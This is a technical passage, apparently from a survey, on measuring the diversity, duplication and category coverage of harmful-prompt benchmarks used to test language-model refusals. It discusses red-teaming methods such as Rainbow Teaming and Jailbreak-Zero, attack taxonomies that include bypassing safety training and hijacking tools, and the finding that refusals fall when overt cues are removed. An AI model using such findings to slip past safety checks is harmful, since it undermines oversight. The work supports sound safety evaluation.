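- **Identical pairs:** the lock question twice and the forgery question twice. Similarity is 1 within a pair and 0 between pairs.
- **Two requests in two styles:** each question once in slang and once in formal English. Suppose that similarity is 0.5 for prompts that share either the request or the style, and 0 for those that share neither.
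- **Evenly spaced:** four prompts with a similarity of 1/3 for every pair.

In every set, the six similarities add up to 2, so the mean is 1/3, but the eigenvalues of *K*/4 differ. They are ½, ½, 0 and 0 for the identical pairs; ½, ¼, ¼ and 0 for the requests in two styles; and ½, ⅙, ⅙ and ⅙ for the evenly spaced prompts. For the identical pairs, the entropy is ln 2, which gives a Vendi Score of 2. For the evenly spaced prompts, it is ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 6 = 1.24, which gives a score of 3.46.

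| Measure | Identical pairs | Two requests in two styles | Evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance (*k* = 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Clusters at threshold 0.9 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Near-duplicate share at 0.9 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Vendi Score | 2.00 | 2.83 | 3.46 |

The three sets look equally diverse if only the mean is reported, although one contains just two different prompts. The threshold measures detect the copies but do not separate the other two sets. Nearest-neighbour distance separates all three at *k* = 1. At *k* = 2, however, the distance to the second neighbour is 1 for the identical pairs and 0.67 for the evenly spaced prompts, so the set with the copies scores higher.

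Friedman and Dieng use coloured shapes to show that the Vendi Score rises when items vary in two independent ways, while the mean does not. The middle column shows the same effect. This is useful if both kinds of variation matter, but the middle set contains only two requests, so 2.83 is not an effective number of requests.

### DCScore and NovelSum

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, propose DCScore, which replaces the eigenvalues with a classification exercise. Each prompt is its own class, and the score adds up the probabilities of assigning each prompt to its own class:

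DCScore = Σᵢ exp(*s*(*i*, *i*)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*(*i*, *j*)/τ)

If a prompt has an exact copy, the calculation splits its probability between two classes, so duplicates lower the total. The temperature τ sets how sharply the calculation separates similar prompts.

Zhu and colleagues present DCScore as an effective number that runs from 1 to *n*. The score can equal 1, but it only approaches *n* as τ becomes very small. Four prompts with similarity 0 to each other score 1.90 at τ = 1, not 4. Lowering τ to 0.1 brings their score close to 4, but then the evenly spaced prompts also score 3.98, and anything short of a close match counts as entirely new. When Zhu and colleagues varied τ, low values weakened the score's agreement with known differences in diversity and sometimes reversed it. The values of τ that make the score easiest to interpret may therefore be poor choices for ranking datasets.

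The main argument for DCScore is speed. It doesn't need eigenvalues, so its last stage takes about *n*² steps, while the general Vendi calculation takes *n*³. For 64,000 texts and a non-linear similarity function, Zhu and colleagues measured 117 seconds for DCScore and 449 for the Vendi Score. With the inner product, which equals cosine similarity for vectors of length 1, the Vendi Score was faster, taking 76 seconds compared with 112 for DCScore.

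It isn't clearly more accurate either. Zhu and colleagues generated texts at different sampling temperatures (a setting, separate from τ, that controls how random a model's output is) and checked whether each measure ranked the more random sets as more diverse. Rank correlations were between 0.98 and 1.00 for both DCScore and the Vendi Score, and between 0.97 and 0.99 for Distinct-n, which only counts word sequences. Since a higher temperature varies both wording and content, this test can't show whether a measure captures content.

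NovelSum, which Yang and colleagues propose, changes the sum of distances in two ways:

NovelSum = Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/*r*(*i*, *j*))^α · σ(*j*)^β · *d*(*i*, *j*), for all *j* ≠ *i*

The rank *r*(*i*, *j*) is 1 if *j* is the closest prompt to *i*, 2 if the second closest, and so on, and closer prompts count for more. The density factor σ(*j*) is 1 divided by the sum of the distances from *j* to its *K* nearest neighbours in the pool from which the builder selected the set. This factor increases distances in crowded regions. The exponents α and β control the strength of the two adjustments.

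The table shows both new measures for the three sets. The calculation omits NovelSum's density factor, because the example has no source pool, and sets α to 1.

| Measure | Identical pairs | Two requests in two styles | Evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCScore, τ = 1 | 1.46 | 1.55 | 1.57 |
| DCScore, τ = 0.1 | 2.00 | 3.95 | 3.98 |
| Sum of distances | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Sum weighted by rank | 3.33 | 4.33 | 4.89 |

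The rank weights alone can separate sets that the plain sum scores equally. The density factor is more questionable for harmful prompts. Yang and colleagues introduced it because subjects such as mathematics and programming have many instructions that look similar but teach different things. A region of a harmful-prompt pool may be crowded for other reasons, such as a generator reusing one template, and the factor would then reward small variations of that template. As written, the factor is also undefined for a prompt with *K* exact copies in the pool, which could well happen in logs. A published benchmark such as AdvBench has no obvious source pool, so the evaluator would have to choose one, and the choice would change the score.

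### Near-duplicates in AdvBench and HarmBench

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, applied the near-duplicate share to AdvBench's 520 prompts and to the 200 standard behaviours in HarmBench. They first plotted the 40 most frequent single words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases in the two datasets combined. Stock phrases dominate, among them "without getting caught", "step-by-step instructions" and "commit identity theft". Golchin and Wetter call these "triggering cues", expressions so openly negative that a model may refuse because of them alone. Since AdvBench supplies 72% of the combined prompts, the plots can't show how far the pattern holds for HarmBench.

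They then computed cosine similarities with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small general-purpose embedding model, and counted near-duplicates at thresholds from 0.7 to 0.99. For comparison, they drew random samples of the same sizes from GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems. Sample size affects the near-duplicate rate, as it does Self-BLEU. At a threshold of 0.85, about 6% of problems had a near-duplicate in the GSM8K sample of 520, but only 3.5% did in the sample of 200.

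| Dataset | Threshold | Share with a near-duplicate | Same-sized arithmetic sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.85 | about 89% | about 6% |
| AdvBench | 0.95 | over 45% | not stated |
| AdvBench | 0.99 | over 11% | not stated |
| HarmBench | 0.85 | 16% | 3.5% |

Only about 11% of AdvBench was therefore unique at a threshold of 0.85, compared with nearly 94% of the arithmetic sample. For their later experiments, Golchin and Wetter kept one prompt from each cluster at a threshold of 0.9. This left 207 of AdvBench's 520 prompts, a loss of 60%, but all 200 of HarmBench's. The HarmBench result is surprising because 16% of its prompts were near-duplicates at 0.85. Both figures can be right only if the closest match for each of those prompts has a similarity between 0.85 and 0.9.

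AdvBench contains enough duplicates that the finding holds despite some doubt about the exact threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, removing duplicates would delete at least 22% of the prompts, and any average over the full set counts the repeated requests several times. Golchin and Wetter point out that one cluster of duplicates may dominate a random subset, which would distort studies that test on a sample. Prompts also repeat across datasets. StrongREJECT, another safety benchmark, takes 25 of its 313 prompts directly from AdvBench.

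The number of these prompts that repeat the same request is less certain. Golchin and Wetter treat pairs with similarity above 0.9 as having identical malicious intent and support this with examples. They also note that many prompts in these datasets share their opening words, which can raise similarity overall, and they chose their embedding model partly to reduce this effect. They don't report how often a person would agree that two linked prompts ask for the same thing, so some of the 60% could be different requests in the same sentence frame.

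The arithmetic baseline does not settle this either. Golchin and Wetter call it lenient because nobody expects arithmetic problems to be unusual or carefully crafted. But each of these problems is a short story with its own characters, objects and numbers, while AdvBench consists of one-line instructions. Harmless one-line instructions would make a closer comparison, because length and format would then explain less of the gap.

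Golchin and Wetter go further and argue that the datasets misrepresent real attacks, which they define as well crafted, driven by hidden intent and unlike everyday prompts. They cite earlier work on social engineering, evasion of filters and unusual inputs, but they don't compare the datasets with any log of real conversations, so their statement that even minimally skilled attackers rarely use such open language is an assumption. Duplication in the datasets doesn't support it, since real users also repeat themselves, as the copied jailbreaks in WildChat show. Similarity within a dataset also doesn't show how far the dataset is from everyday prompts. Counting the stock phrases in AdvBench and in the harmful part of a log would test the claim about language directly.

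They also found that models refused much less often once the overt cues were removed from the requests, so refusal rates on these datasets probably overstate how well models handle less blunt wording. This result is about the prompts' wording, so it would matter even if every prompt were unique.

### Why thresholds do not transfer between models

Golchin and Wetter's cut-off of 0.9 applies to one embedding model. In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) counted two jailbreaks as different only if their similarity was below 0.75, a value they credit to the paper that introduced the Nomic embedding model. A pair with a similarity of 0.8 would count as duplicates under their rule but as separate prompts under Golchin and Wetter's. We can't tell from the cut-offs alone which rule is stricter, because the same pair could score 0.8 in one model and 0.9 in another.

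The same similarity threshold can select different pairs of prompts under different embedding models. Suppose one model gives every prompt a vector of length 1, and a second model uses the same vectors with one extra coordinate that is always 1. The extra coordinate adds no information about the prompts, but it changes each cosine similarity from *s* to (*s* + 1)/2. Unrelated prompts move from 0 to 0.5, and a pair at 0.8 moves to 0.9. The order of the pairs stays the same, but a threshold of 0.75 in the second model selects the same pairs as a threshold of 0.5 in the first.

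Real embedding models differ in less regular ways, but many place all texts in a fairly narrow range of directions, so even unrelated texts have clearly positive similarity. Researchers call this anisotropy. It also affects measures without a threshold, such as the Vendi Score. In the calculation above, four unrelated prompts score 4 in the first model and 2.93 in the second.

A threshold therefore needs calibration for each model and, ideally, for each type of prompt. People can label a sample of pairs as the same or different requests, and the threshold can then be set to the value that best reproduces their labels. Reporting near-duplicate shares at several thresholds, as Golchin and Wetter do, at least shows whether a conclusion depends on one value.

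### Topic, style and intent in one number

Calibration can't fully solve the problem, because a single similarity score mixes topic, style and intent. A question about how burglars pick locks and one about how locksmiths do it may score as near-duplicates, even though a policy might treat them differently. Two versions of the burglary question, one asked bluntly and the other inside a long story, may score as unrelated.

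Zhu and colleagues compared DCScore with human judgement by having three people rank generated datasets by diversity. The rank correlation with DCScore ranged from 0.79 to 0.90, and was lowest for two types of dataset in which many texts began with the same words. The raters tended to ignore the repeated openings and judge what followed, but the openings still influenced the embeddings. Harmful prompts written to a template have this structure too, so embedding scores may understate the variety of their requests.

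The opposite error is also possible. Bravansky and colleagues summarised 1,000 jailbreaks from an existing dataset as a list of features, which are yes-or-no statements about a text's tone, setting or structure. A language model then wrote new prompts to match features drawn from the list. The team varied the list from 5 to 50 features and measured the prompts' diversity with embedding similarity. The scores improved until the list reached about 20 features and then hardly changed.

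The plateau may mean that 20 features capture nearly all the variety in the original jailbreaks. Bravansky and colleagues suggest that it may instead come from the metric, which may not detect differences finer than basic sentence similarity. The small number of prompts could also explain it. In the main experiment, the team wrote 30 prompts for every harmful request and used four features in each. Five features allow only five combinations of four, so some of the 30 prompts must share a combination. Twenty features allow 4,845 combinations, far more than 30 prompts can use, so the 230,300 combinations from 50 features would add little variety that so small a sample could show.

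The same uncertainty affects their main comparison. Prompts based on the 20 features had almost the same average similarity as prompts based on 500 clusters of tactics from an earlier project, differing by at most 0.02 for each of three target models. Bravansky and colleagues conclude that the short list preserves the diversity of the long one. But if the metric stops changing beyond a certain level of variety, the scores would be nearly equal even if the long list produced more varied tactics.

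Havrilla and colleagues consider it practically impossible to choose one definitive measure, since different measures track model performance in different settings. For harmful prompts, the choice of similarity function may matter more than the choice of formula. The Vendi Score can use similarity functions other than cosine, as long as the resulting matrix has no negative eigenvalues. If annotators label the request behind each prompt, the evaluator can set similarity to 1 for prompts with the same request and 0 otherwise. The two requests in two styles then score exactly 2, and a separate calculation with style labels also gives 2. Each score now measures one property, but the request score depends on how finely the annotators divide the requests.

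## Counting harm categories and attack tactics

Instead of computing similarity scores, an evaluator can choose a taxonomy (a list of harm categories with definitions), assign each prompt to a category based on what it asks for, and count the prompts in each. The resulting histogram is easy to read and to check by hand, but it depends heavily on the taxonomy. The same prompts can look balanced under one taxonomy and full of gaps under another.

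### Coverage, entropy and the effective number of categories

As before, *K* is the number of categories and *p*ₖ the share of prompts in category *k*. Four numbers summarise the histogram:

- **Category coverage:** the share of the *K* categories that contain a prompt.
- **Shannon entropy:** *H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ, in units called nats. It is 0 if all prompts fall in one category and ln *K* if every category has the same number.
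- **Evenness:** *H* / ln *K*, which runs from 0 to 1.
- **Effective number of categories:** exp(*H*), the ecological measure behind the Vendi Score, applied to categories instead of species.

Suppose a set has 50 prompts on fraud, 30 on hate, 10 on self-harm and 10 on weapons. The four entropy terms are 0.347, 0.361, 0.230 and 0.230, which add up to 1.168 nats. Evenness is 1.168/1.386 = 0.84, and the effective number is exp(1.168) = 3.2. Now suppose the evaluator switches to a taxonomy with four more categories, none of which occurs in the set.

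| Measure | Four categories | Same prompts, eight categories |
|---|---|---|
| Category coverage | 100% | 50% |
| Entropy | 1.168 | 1.168 |
| Evenness | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Effective number | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Evenness falls by a third although no prompt has changed, so evenness figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same taxonomy. The effective number stays the same, so it can't reveal the four gaps.

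*ASPIRE* (2026), which describes an automated tool for testing AI agents, pairs evenness with the Gini-Simpson index, 1 − Σ *p*ₖ². This is the probability that two randomly drawn items belong to different categories, and it is 0.64 in the example. Evenness penalises the omission of rare categories less heavily than the paper claims in recommending it. If three categories are equally common and a fourth is empty, evenness is 0.79, and moving 1% of the prompts into the fourth raises it only to 0.82. The Gini-Simpson index moves even less, from 0.667 to 0.673. Coverage rises from 75% to 100%, which makes it the most useful of the three measures for a worst-case test.

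A dataset builder can deliberately make category counts even. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026) has 5,717 Kazakh prompts in 11 categories, with 506 to 562 in each, which gives an effective number of about 10.99. The prompts average six words, and the category counts don't show how much the prompts within a category differ. The pipeline in *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026), which builds tests for models that read images and text, selects partly for evenness. It scores each candidate by how much it would raise the set's entropy, divided by ln *K*, and averages this with the candidate's embedding distance from the closest item already selected. As with ROUGE-L filtering, a high score on the selected set mainly reflects the selection rule.

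### What finer taxonomies revealed about older sets

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) merged the taxonomies of ten earlier datasets and split broad categories such as "illegal activities" into narrower ones. GPT-4 then sorted the datasets' prompts into these categories, or into "Others" if none fit. Four of the researchers read the prompts in "Others", decided whether the taxonomy needed new categories, and repeated the process until they agreed that it did not. The final taxonomy has 44 categories in four domains.

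The 3,656 earlier prompts were spread very unevenly across these categories. Fraud, sexual content, social stereotypes and system intrusion had many prompts, while self-harm had only about a third as many as the largest categories. Animal-related crimes and violations of personal privacy also had few. To correct this, Xie and colleagues built a balanced set of 440 prompts, ten per category. They had to write or substantially rewrite many of them, and only 26 are identical to prompts in the earlier datasets.

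Because this taxonomy comes from the ten datasets, it is good at revealing imbalance among the harms they contain but poorly suited to revealing a harm they all lack. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a taxonomy, AIR 2024, based on eight government regulations and 16 company policies. It has four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories. Of the 45 categories at the third level, HarmBench covers 12 (27%), the benchmark HEx-PHI covers 23 (51%), and SALAD-Bench, which combines eight public datasets, covers 32 (71%). For 21 of the 45, at most one of the three benchmarks has any prompts. None of the three has prompts on automated decisions about people (such as who gets a loan), non-consensual nudity or attempts to deter people from voting.

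HarmBench therefore covers 100% of its own list and 27% of this one. A good score on it is no evidence of compliance with most of what those regulations and policies mention, though the lower figure does not make HarmBench a bad test of the harms it targets.

Later audits have used other lists. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) mapped 194,955 benchmark questions to the risks in the European Union's AI Act and found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or AI research ability. An evaluator would test these abilities with long tasks, so the zeros reflect the question format as much as neglect, and no set of harmful prompts could properly fill these gaps.

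A histogram can't show a harm that its taxonomy leaves out, and adding prompts to the existing categories won't fill the gap. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) audited 174 categories from 17 safety systems, benchmarks and policy frameworks. None explicitly covers a child who mentions in passing that someone may be harming them. One framework has a category called "Domestic Harm, Neglect & Home Instability", but its definition governs what the model must not say. Only 15 of the 174 concern the user's own situation, and none of these is about ongoing harm from another person.

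The example also shows why an audit should map labels by their definitions, not their names. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) does this for datasets that use at least ten labelling schemes with no direct correspondence, from yes-or-no offensiveness to hierarchies of twelve hazards. It maps a label to one of six common categories only if the label's published definition fits, and it records the reason for every decision. Readers can then dispute a mapping, though six categories are too few to show gaps in fine detail.

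### Grids of harms and tactics

Some taxonomies mix kinds of harm with attack tactics. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) describes XSafety, which has 14 categories: eight kinds of harm, such as insults and crime, and six "instruction attacks", such as role play. A role-play prompt about a crime belongs in both groups, so counting it only once leaves out either the harm or the tactic.

A grid with harm categories on one axis and attack tactics on the other records both for each prompt. Coverage is then the share of cells that contain at least one prompt. This is stricter than checking the two lists separately. For example, a dataset meant to cover two harms (fraud and hate speech) and two tactics (role play and slang) might have five prompts that ask about fraud through role play and five that ask for hate speech in slang. Each harm and each tactic appears in five prompts, but two of the four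 cells are empty.

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) introduced such a grid to automated red teaming. The method searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and files them by risk category and attack style. In the safety experiments of the thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), one of the two success measures guards against misfiled prompts by counting a prompt only if the model's response violates the risk category of that prompt's cell. *Rainbow Teaming* acknowledges that its categories are fixed in advance and that the grid limits the number of prompts. With one prompt per cell, a 10-by-10 grid holds at most 100 prompts, and a full grid always has the same number of prompts in each risk category and the same number for each attack style.

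Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) report coverage as a main result in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*. They argue that word overlap and embedding similarity may miss real differences in harm and tactic, and they measure coverage on a grid that crosses the risk categories of Llama Guard 3, one of Meta's safety classifiers, with an extended list of the styles in *Rainbow Teaming*. Prompts from AdvBench and a second dataset covered 11% of the cells on Llama-3.1-8B, 12% on Gemma-2-9B and 13% on Qwen2.5-7B.

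The same prompts produced different figures because Llama Guard assigns the risk category after reading both the prompt and the model's response, so coverage depends partly on the model. A cell can also be covered without containing a successful attack. The prompts filled slightly more cells on Gemma than on Llama, but their harmfulness scores across the grid totaled only 2.2 on Gemma and 6.6 on Llama. After training with Wang and colleagues' method, the generated prompts covered 97% to 99% of the cells. The models that judged risk and style had also supplied the training reward, so some of that gain may come from prompts that score well with those models but look similar to a human reader.

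The dependence on the tested model is stronger in Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, where only successful prompts count. Their grid combines *P* = 14 Llama Guard policies with *L* = 8 languages:

coverage = (1/*PL*) Σ Σ [*x*(*p*, *l*) > *N*]

Here *x*(*p*, *l*) is the number of different successful prompts that the method finds for policy *p* in language *l*, and the bracket equals 1 if this number exceeds *N* and 0 otherwise. Hu and colleagues allow 10,000 attempts per pair and set *N* to 1,000. They count a prompt as different if its bigram similarity with every earlier success is below one third. Without that rule, tiny edits to one successful prompt could push the count for a pair above *N*.

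A pair therefore counts only if more than a tenth of the attempts succeed and differ from each other. If, for every pair, 12% of attempts succeed on one model and 9% of the same attempts succeed on another, coverage is 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Hu and colleagues point out that high coverage can mean either a better attack method or a less safe model. The measure is useful for comparing methods on one model, or models under one method. It is less useful for judging a finished dataset, which would need at least 112,112 successful prompts to cover all 112 pairs. Hu and colleagues measure variety separately, as the number of topic clusters among 1,000 successful prompts.

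Coverage also depends on the unit of counting. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) classifies 507 types of attack, most of them taken from a collection of 932 papers. Its grid has four targets (bypassing safety training, hijacking tools, extracting information and disrupting service) and six techniques, each defined by the defence it gets around. HarmBench and two benchmarks for AI agents, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, together cover at most six of the 24 cells (25%). No benchmark in the paper's audit tests service disruption.

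| Unit | HarmBench's share |
|---|---|
| Cells of the grid | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| Attack types that lie in those cells | 364 of 507 (72%) |
| Attack types tested, if each method matches one type | at most 18 of 507 (4%) |

HarmBench covers the part of the grid where most published attacks fall, but samples it thinly. The 25% headline figure shows neither fact. The denominator is also debatable, since five of the 24 cells contain no known attack type and tests could not be expected for all five. Yet the two agent benchmarks are counted as covering one of those five, which suggests that the labels were applied differently when classifying attacks and when auditing benchmarks.

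### Labelling errors and prompts with several harms

Most of these counts rely on a language model to assign the labels. Iyer and colleagues had people check 200 of their automatic classifications and found 92% correct. When two people labelled the same 115 items, they chose the same cell for 86%. Their kappa for individual attack types, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.70. A second language model agreed with the original labels on the target for 94.5% of the 200 items, but on the more specific cell for only 80.5%.

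Labelling errors tend to make a set look broader than it is. If 8% of the 3,656 prompts in Xie and colleagues' audit had wrong labels, that would be about 290 errors, or nearly seven per category if spread evenly. A category with no genuine prompts would then appear to have about seven. Real errors cluster in neighbouring categories, so some empty categories would stay empty and others would gain many more than seven prompts. People should therefore read the prompts in every rare category before counting it as covered, which takes little time because there are few of them.

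Xie and colleagues told GPT-4 to choose "Others" whenever it was unsure. This reduces the number of prompts in the wrong category, but it may keep unusual prompts out of the categories where they matter most. A prompt that GPT-4 confidently assigns to the wrong category would not reach the people who review "Others".

One prompt can also request several harms, which makes categories harder to count. Xie and colleagues' sample prompt for property crime asks how to break into a house, get into the owner's laptop and steal passwords and financial records. The prompt would fit their categories for system intrusion and personal information equally well, but their classifier returns only one label.

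An evaluator has at least three ways to count such prompts. Take 100 burglary prompts, 40 of which also ask for private data:

- With one label per prompt, all 100 may go to burglary. Coverage misses privacy altogether, and the effective number is 1.
- Splitting each double prompt into halves gives 80 for burglary and 20 for privacy, with an effective number of 1.65.
- Counting it fully in both categories gives 100 and 40. After rescaling the shares to add up to 1, the effective number is 1.82.

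When a prompt combines two harms, such as burglary and a privacy violation, giving it both labels is better for measuring coverage because the prompt provides evidence on both. For calculating each category's share of the dataset, splitting the prompt's count between the two categories keeps the total equal to the number of prompts. In a worst-case test, a model may refuse the combined request because of the burglary alone, so the refusal doesn't show that the model protects private data.

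### How fine the categories should be

A finer taxonomy can raise the effective number of categories but never lower it, because splitting a category never lowers entropy. Comparing a set that spans 30 effective categories with one that spans 10 is therefore meaningful only if both counts use the same taxonomy. Coverage usually falls under a finer taxonomy, but it rises if the splits occur mainly in areas the set already covers, as the 17% and 72% for HarmBench show.

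Zeng and colleagues compared benchmarks at the level of 45 categories because it was specific enough to be informative and general enough to map other datasets onto. But in their results, individual models' refusal rates varied within these categories. Models refused most hate speech about age, but many refused much less hate speech about occupation, gender or genetic information. Within self-injury, they refused questions about cutting less often than questions about suicide or eating disorders. A benchmark could cover both hate speech and self-injury and still miss these weak points.

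Xie and colleagues justify fine categories by noting that developers' policies differ. A developer who allows legal advice can drop that category and keep the rest. This flexibility is necessary for their list, in which one "unsafe" prompt asks for help with an ordinary lease for a house in New Jersey. Researchers can also add up fine counts later without the relabelling that splitting coarse counts would require.

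Finer categories leave fewer prompts in each. SORRY-Bench has ten per category, and a model that refuses all ten could still have a true failure rate of up to 26% in that category (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). AIR-Bench has 5,694 prompts for 314 categories, or about 18 each, but some are rewordings of others in dialect or with an appeal to authority. If every base prompt has one variant of each kind, there are 1,898 base prompts, or about six per category. A sensible compromise is to label prompts with fine categories, use the counts to find gaps, and report failure rates for broader categories.

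### Categories derived from clusters

A taxonomy written in advance can miss distinctions that matter. Yu and colleagues cite work in which prompts under the single label "violent wrongdoing" separated into groups such as operational planning and role-play stories. They recommend clustering the data to find categories.

Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, tried this on five datasets: AEGIS 2.0, BeaverTails, AILuminate, WildGuardMix and one from the company Gretel. They set a sample size of 1,635 prompts per dataset and embedded the prompts with a small MiniLM model. UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data as a map, reduced each embedding to two coordinates. K-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of *k* centres, then divided the map into six clusters.

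GPT-4 labelled each cluster from four prompts near its centre, using the AEGIS 2.0 categories. The paper gives five labels for the six clusters: hate, suicide and self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy, and criminal planning. Gretel's prompts were concentrated in privacy and WildGuardMix's in self-harm. Bennion and colleagues conclude that the prompts fall naturally into six distinct harm categories, citing a silhouette score of 0.470 as support.

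For each point, the silhouette compares *a*, the mean distance to the other points in its cluster, with *b*, the mean distance to the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

The average silhouette over all points is close to 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and about 0 for overlapping ones. But data with no gaps between clusters can still score moderately high. Points spread evenly along a line average 0.63 when k-means cuts the line in half, and points spread evenly over a square average about 0.4 when k-means cuts the square into quarters. On a two-dimensional map, 0.470 is therefore not far above the score of data with no groups.

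Two further choices raised the score. UMAP keeps neighbours together but can distort other distances, as Bennion and colleagues acknowledge, so it may have produced part of the separation between clusters. They also tried different embedding models, distance measures, reduction methods and settings, and chose among them largely by silhouette score. The number of clusters is uncertain too. The silhouette score was highest with six clusters (0.455 in that comparison), while the elbow method, which looks for the point where extra clusters stop helping much, gave five. They chose six partly because the AEGIS taxonomy had led them to expect more categories.

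The score thus supports only the claim that prompts on similar subjects lie near each other on this map. It doesn't establish that the clusters are natural categories. Calculating the silhouette score for the same clusters in the original embedding space would show how much separation UMAP added, and repeating the whole search on artificial data without groups would give a fair baseline. Agreement between the clusters and human labels would be more persuasive than either test.

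Prompt length complicates comparing the datasets. Three of them have median lengths between 55 and 136 characters, while Gretel's dataset and WildGuardMix have medians above 700. These two also have the distinctive emphasis on privacy and self-harm. Since embeddings reflect format as well as subject, the clusters could partly separate long scenarios from short questions. Bennion and colleagues mention length as a possible confounder but do not remove its effect. Labelling the prompts by harm would directly test whether WildGuardMix emphasises self-harm.

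Clustering can find a category that nobody thought of, but only if the prompts contain it. To find categories that all five datasets lack, an evaluator still needs an outside list, such as regulations, or a sample of what users send.

### Even and traffic-weighted histograms

Harmful prompts from real traffic are spread unevenly across harm categories. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorted 200 prompts into Llama Guard 3's 14 hazard categories. A core of 140 prompts, nearly all from SORRY-Bench, has ten in each category. The other 60 are real user prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, sampled with a cap on the number from any one category. Even so, 44 of the 60 concern hate, sexual content or child sexual exploitation, and seven categories have none. The effective number of categories is 14 for the core and 5.7 for the other 60, and the second figure would probably have been lower without the cap.

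A dataset with the same number of prompts in every category has enough in each to expose a weakness, which a worst-case test needs. But its overall score does not directly measure performance in deployment, because the taxonomy determines how much each type of harm counts. In SORRY-Bench, 19 of the 44 categories concern crimes and torts, so that domain makes up 43% of the total. Hate speech has five categories and makes up 11%. Splitting those five into ten would nearly double hate speech's weight without any change in what users ask.

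The formula from Yu and colleagues replaces these weights with prevalence in WildChat. In their main table, the printed results for violence and sexual content did not follow from the inputs. Their appendix has Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates for the two categories reversed, so the main table apparently swapped both the rates and the results between the two rows. The appendix rates give estimates of 120 failures per 100,000 queries for violence and 1,150 for sexual content, which should replace the 153 and 901 calculated earlier.

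The next table applies the formula to Haiku and two of the other 19 models in the appendix, all from 2024 or earlier. Each cell gives the estimated failures per 100,000 queries, followed by the refusal rate.

| Category | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 Instruct 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 1 (0.978) | 1 (0.978) | 5 (0.900) |
| Hate | 7 (0.951) | 13 (0.910) | 25 (0.822) |
| Violence | 120 (0.848) | 136 (0.828) | 164 (0.793) |
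| Sexual content | 1,150 (0.806) | 1,850 (0.688) | 1,174 (0.802) |
| Sum of failures | 1,278 | 2,000 | 1,368 |
| Mean refusal rate | 0.896 | 0.851 | 0.829 |

Claude 3 Opus has a higher mean refusal rate than Llama 3 8B, but its estimated total number of failures is also almost 50% higher. Which model looks safer can therefore depend on whether categories are weighted equally or by traffic. Yu and colleagues state that their weighting preserves the ranking of models, but this is true only within a category, where every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number, and not for the total.

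Both rankings are correct. Opus is safer on self-harm, hate and violence, but this doesn't show in the weighted total because sexual content contributes over 90% of its failures. A developer who wants to prevent rare, severe harm should compare the results category by category, while someone estimating how many forbidden answers a service will produce needs the total.

Yu and colleagues suggest either sampling prompts in proportion to prevalence or reporting weighted figures beside the raw ones. Proportional sampling makes a simple average meaningful, but it leaves almost no prompts for testing self-harm. Collecting the same number of prompts in each category and weighting the results afterwards allows both a meaningful average and a test of each category, but the weighted total then depends mostly on the prompts in one category. With 100 prompts in each of the four categories, nearly all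 the uncertainty in Haiku's total would come from the sexual content prompts, so a builder who cares about the total should collect more of those.

Weighting also requires prevalence figures for the same categories, and these are often missing. When Yu and colleagues made a rough estimate of copyright liability, they could find no figure for how many jailbreaks seek copyrighted text. They instead used the share of all WildChat conversations that contain well-known jailbreak patterns, about 1%. They acknowledged that this probably overstates the risk from jailbreaks and omits people who ask for the text without one. For a test on mental health among US teenagers, they took the relative frequency of each problem from a national survey of risk behaviour. This avoids relying on a single chat log, whose users may not be representative, but it assumes that teenagers ask a chatbot about each problem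 in proportion to how often they have it.

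## Measuring distance to real traffic

An evaluator can compare a prompt set directly with a reference sample of traffic instead of reweighting category results by prevalence. The set may lack prompts that occur in the sample, or it may contain surplus prompts that hardly ever occur there. For a worst-case test, missing prompts are a fault, but surplus prompts may be deliberate, to cover harms too rare to appear in a sample of traffic. If a measure merges both differences into one number, an evaluator can't tell which has occurred.

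### Divergence between category shares

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two lists of shares. With *p*ₖ for the share of category *k* in traffic and *q*ₖ for its share in the prompt set,

KL(traffic‖set) = Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *q*ₖ)

KL(traffic‖set) is 0 if all shares agree and has no upper limit. If 60% of harmful traffic concerns fraud, 30% hate and 10% self-harm, and the set has a third of its prompts in each category, the three terms are 0.6 ln(0.6/0.333) = 0.353, 0.3 ln(0.3/0.333) = −0.032 and 0.1 ln(0.1/0.333) = −0.120, so the divergence is about 0.20 nats. Swapping the two lists gives KL(set‖traffic), which is 0.24.

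*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) uses both directions of KL divergence to compare WildChat users with 24 language models simulating users. KL(real‖simulated) grows when the simulator fails to show behaviour that real users show, and KL(simulated‖real) grows when it shows behaviour that they don't. If a category appears in only one list, one divergence becomes infinite, so Mehri and colleagues add a small constant to every count.

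The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids infinities by comparing each list with the average *m* of the two:

JS = ½ KL(traffic‖*m*) + ½ KL(set‖*m*)

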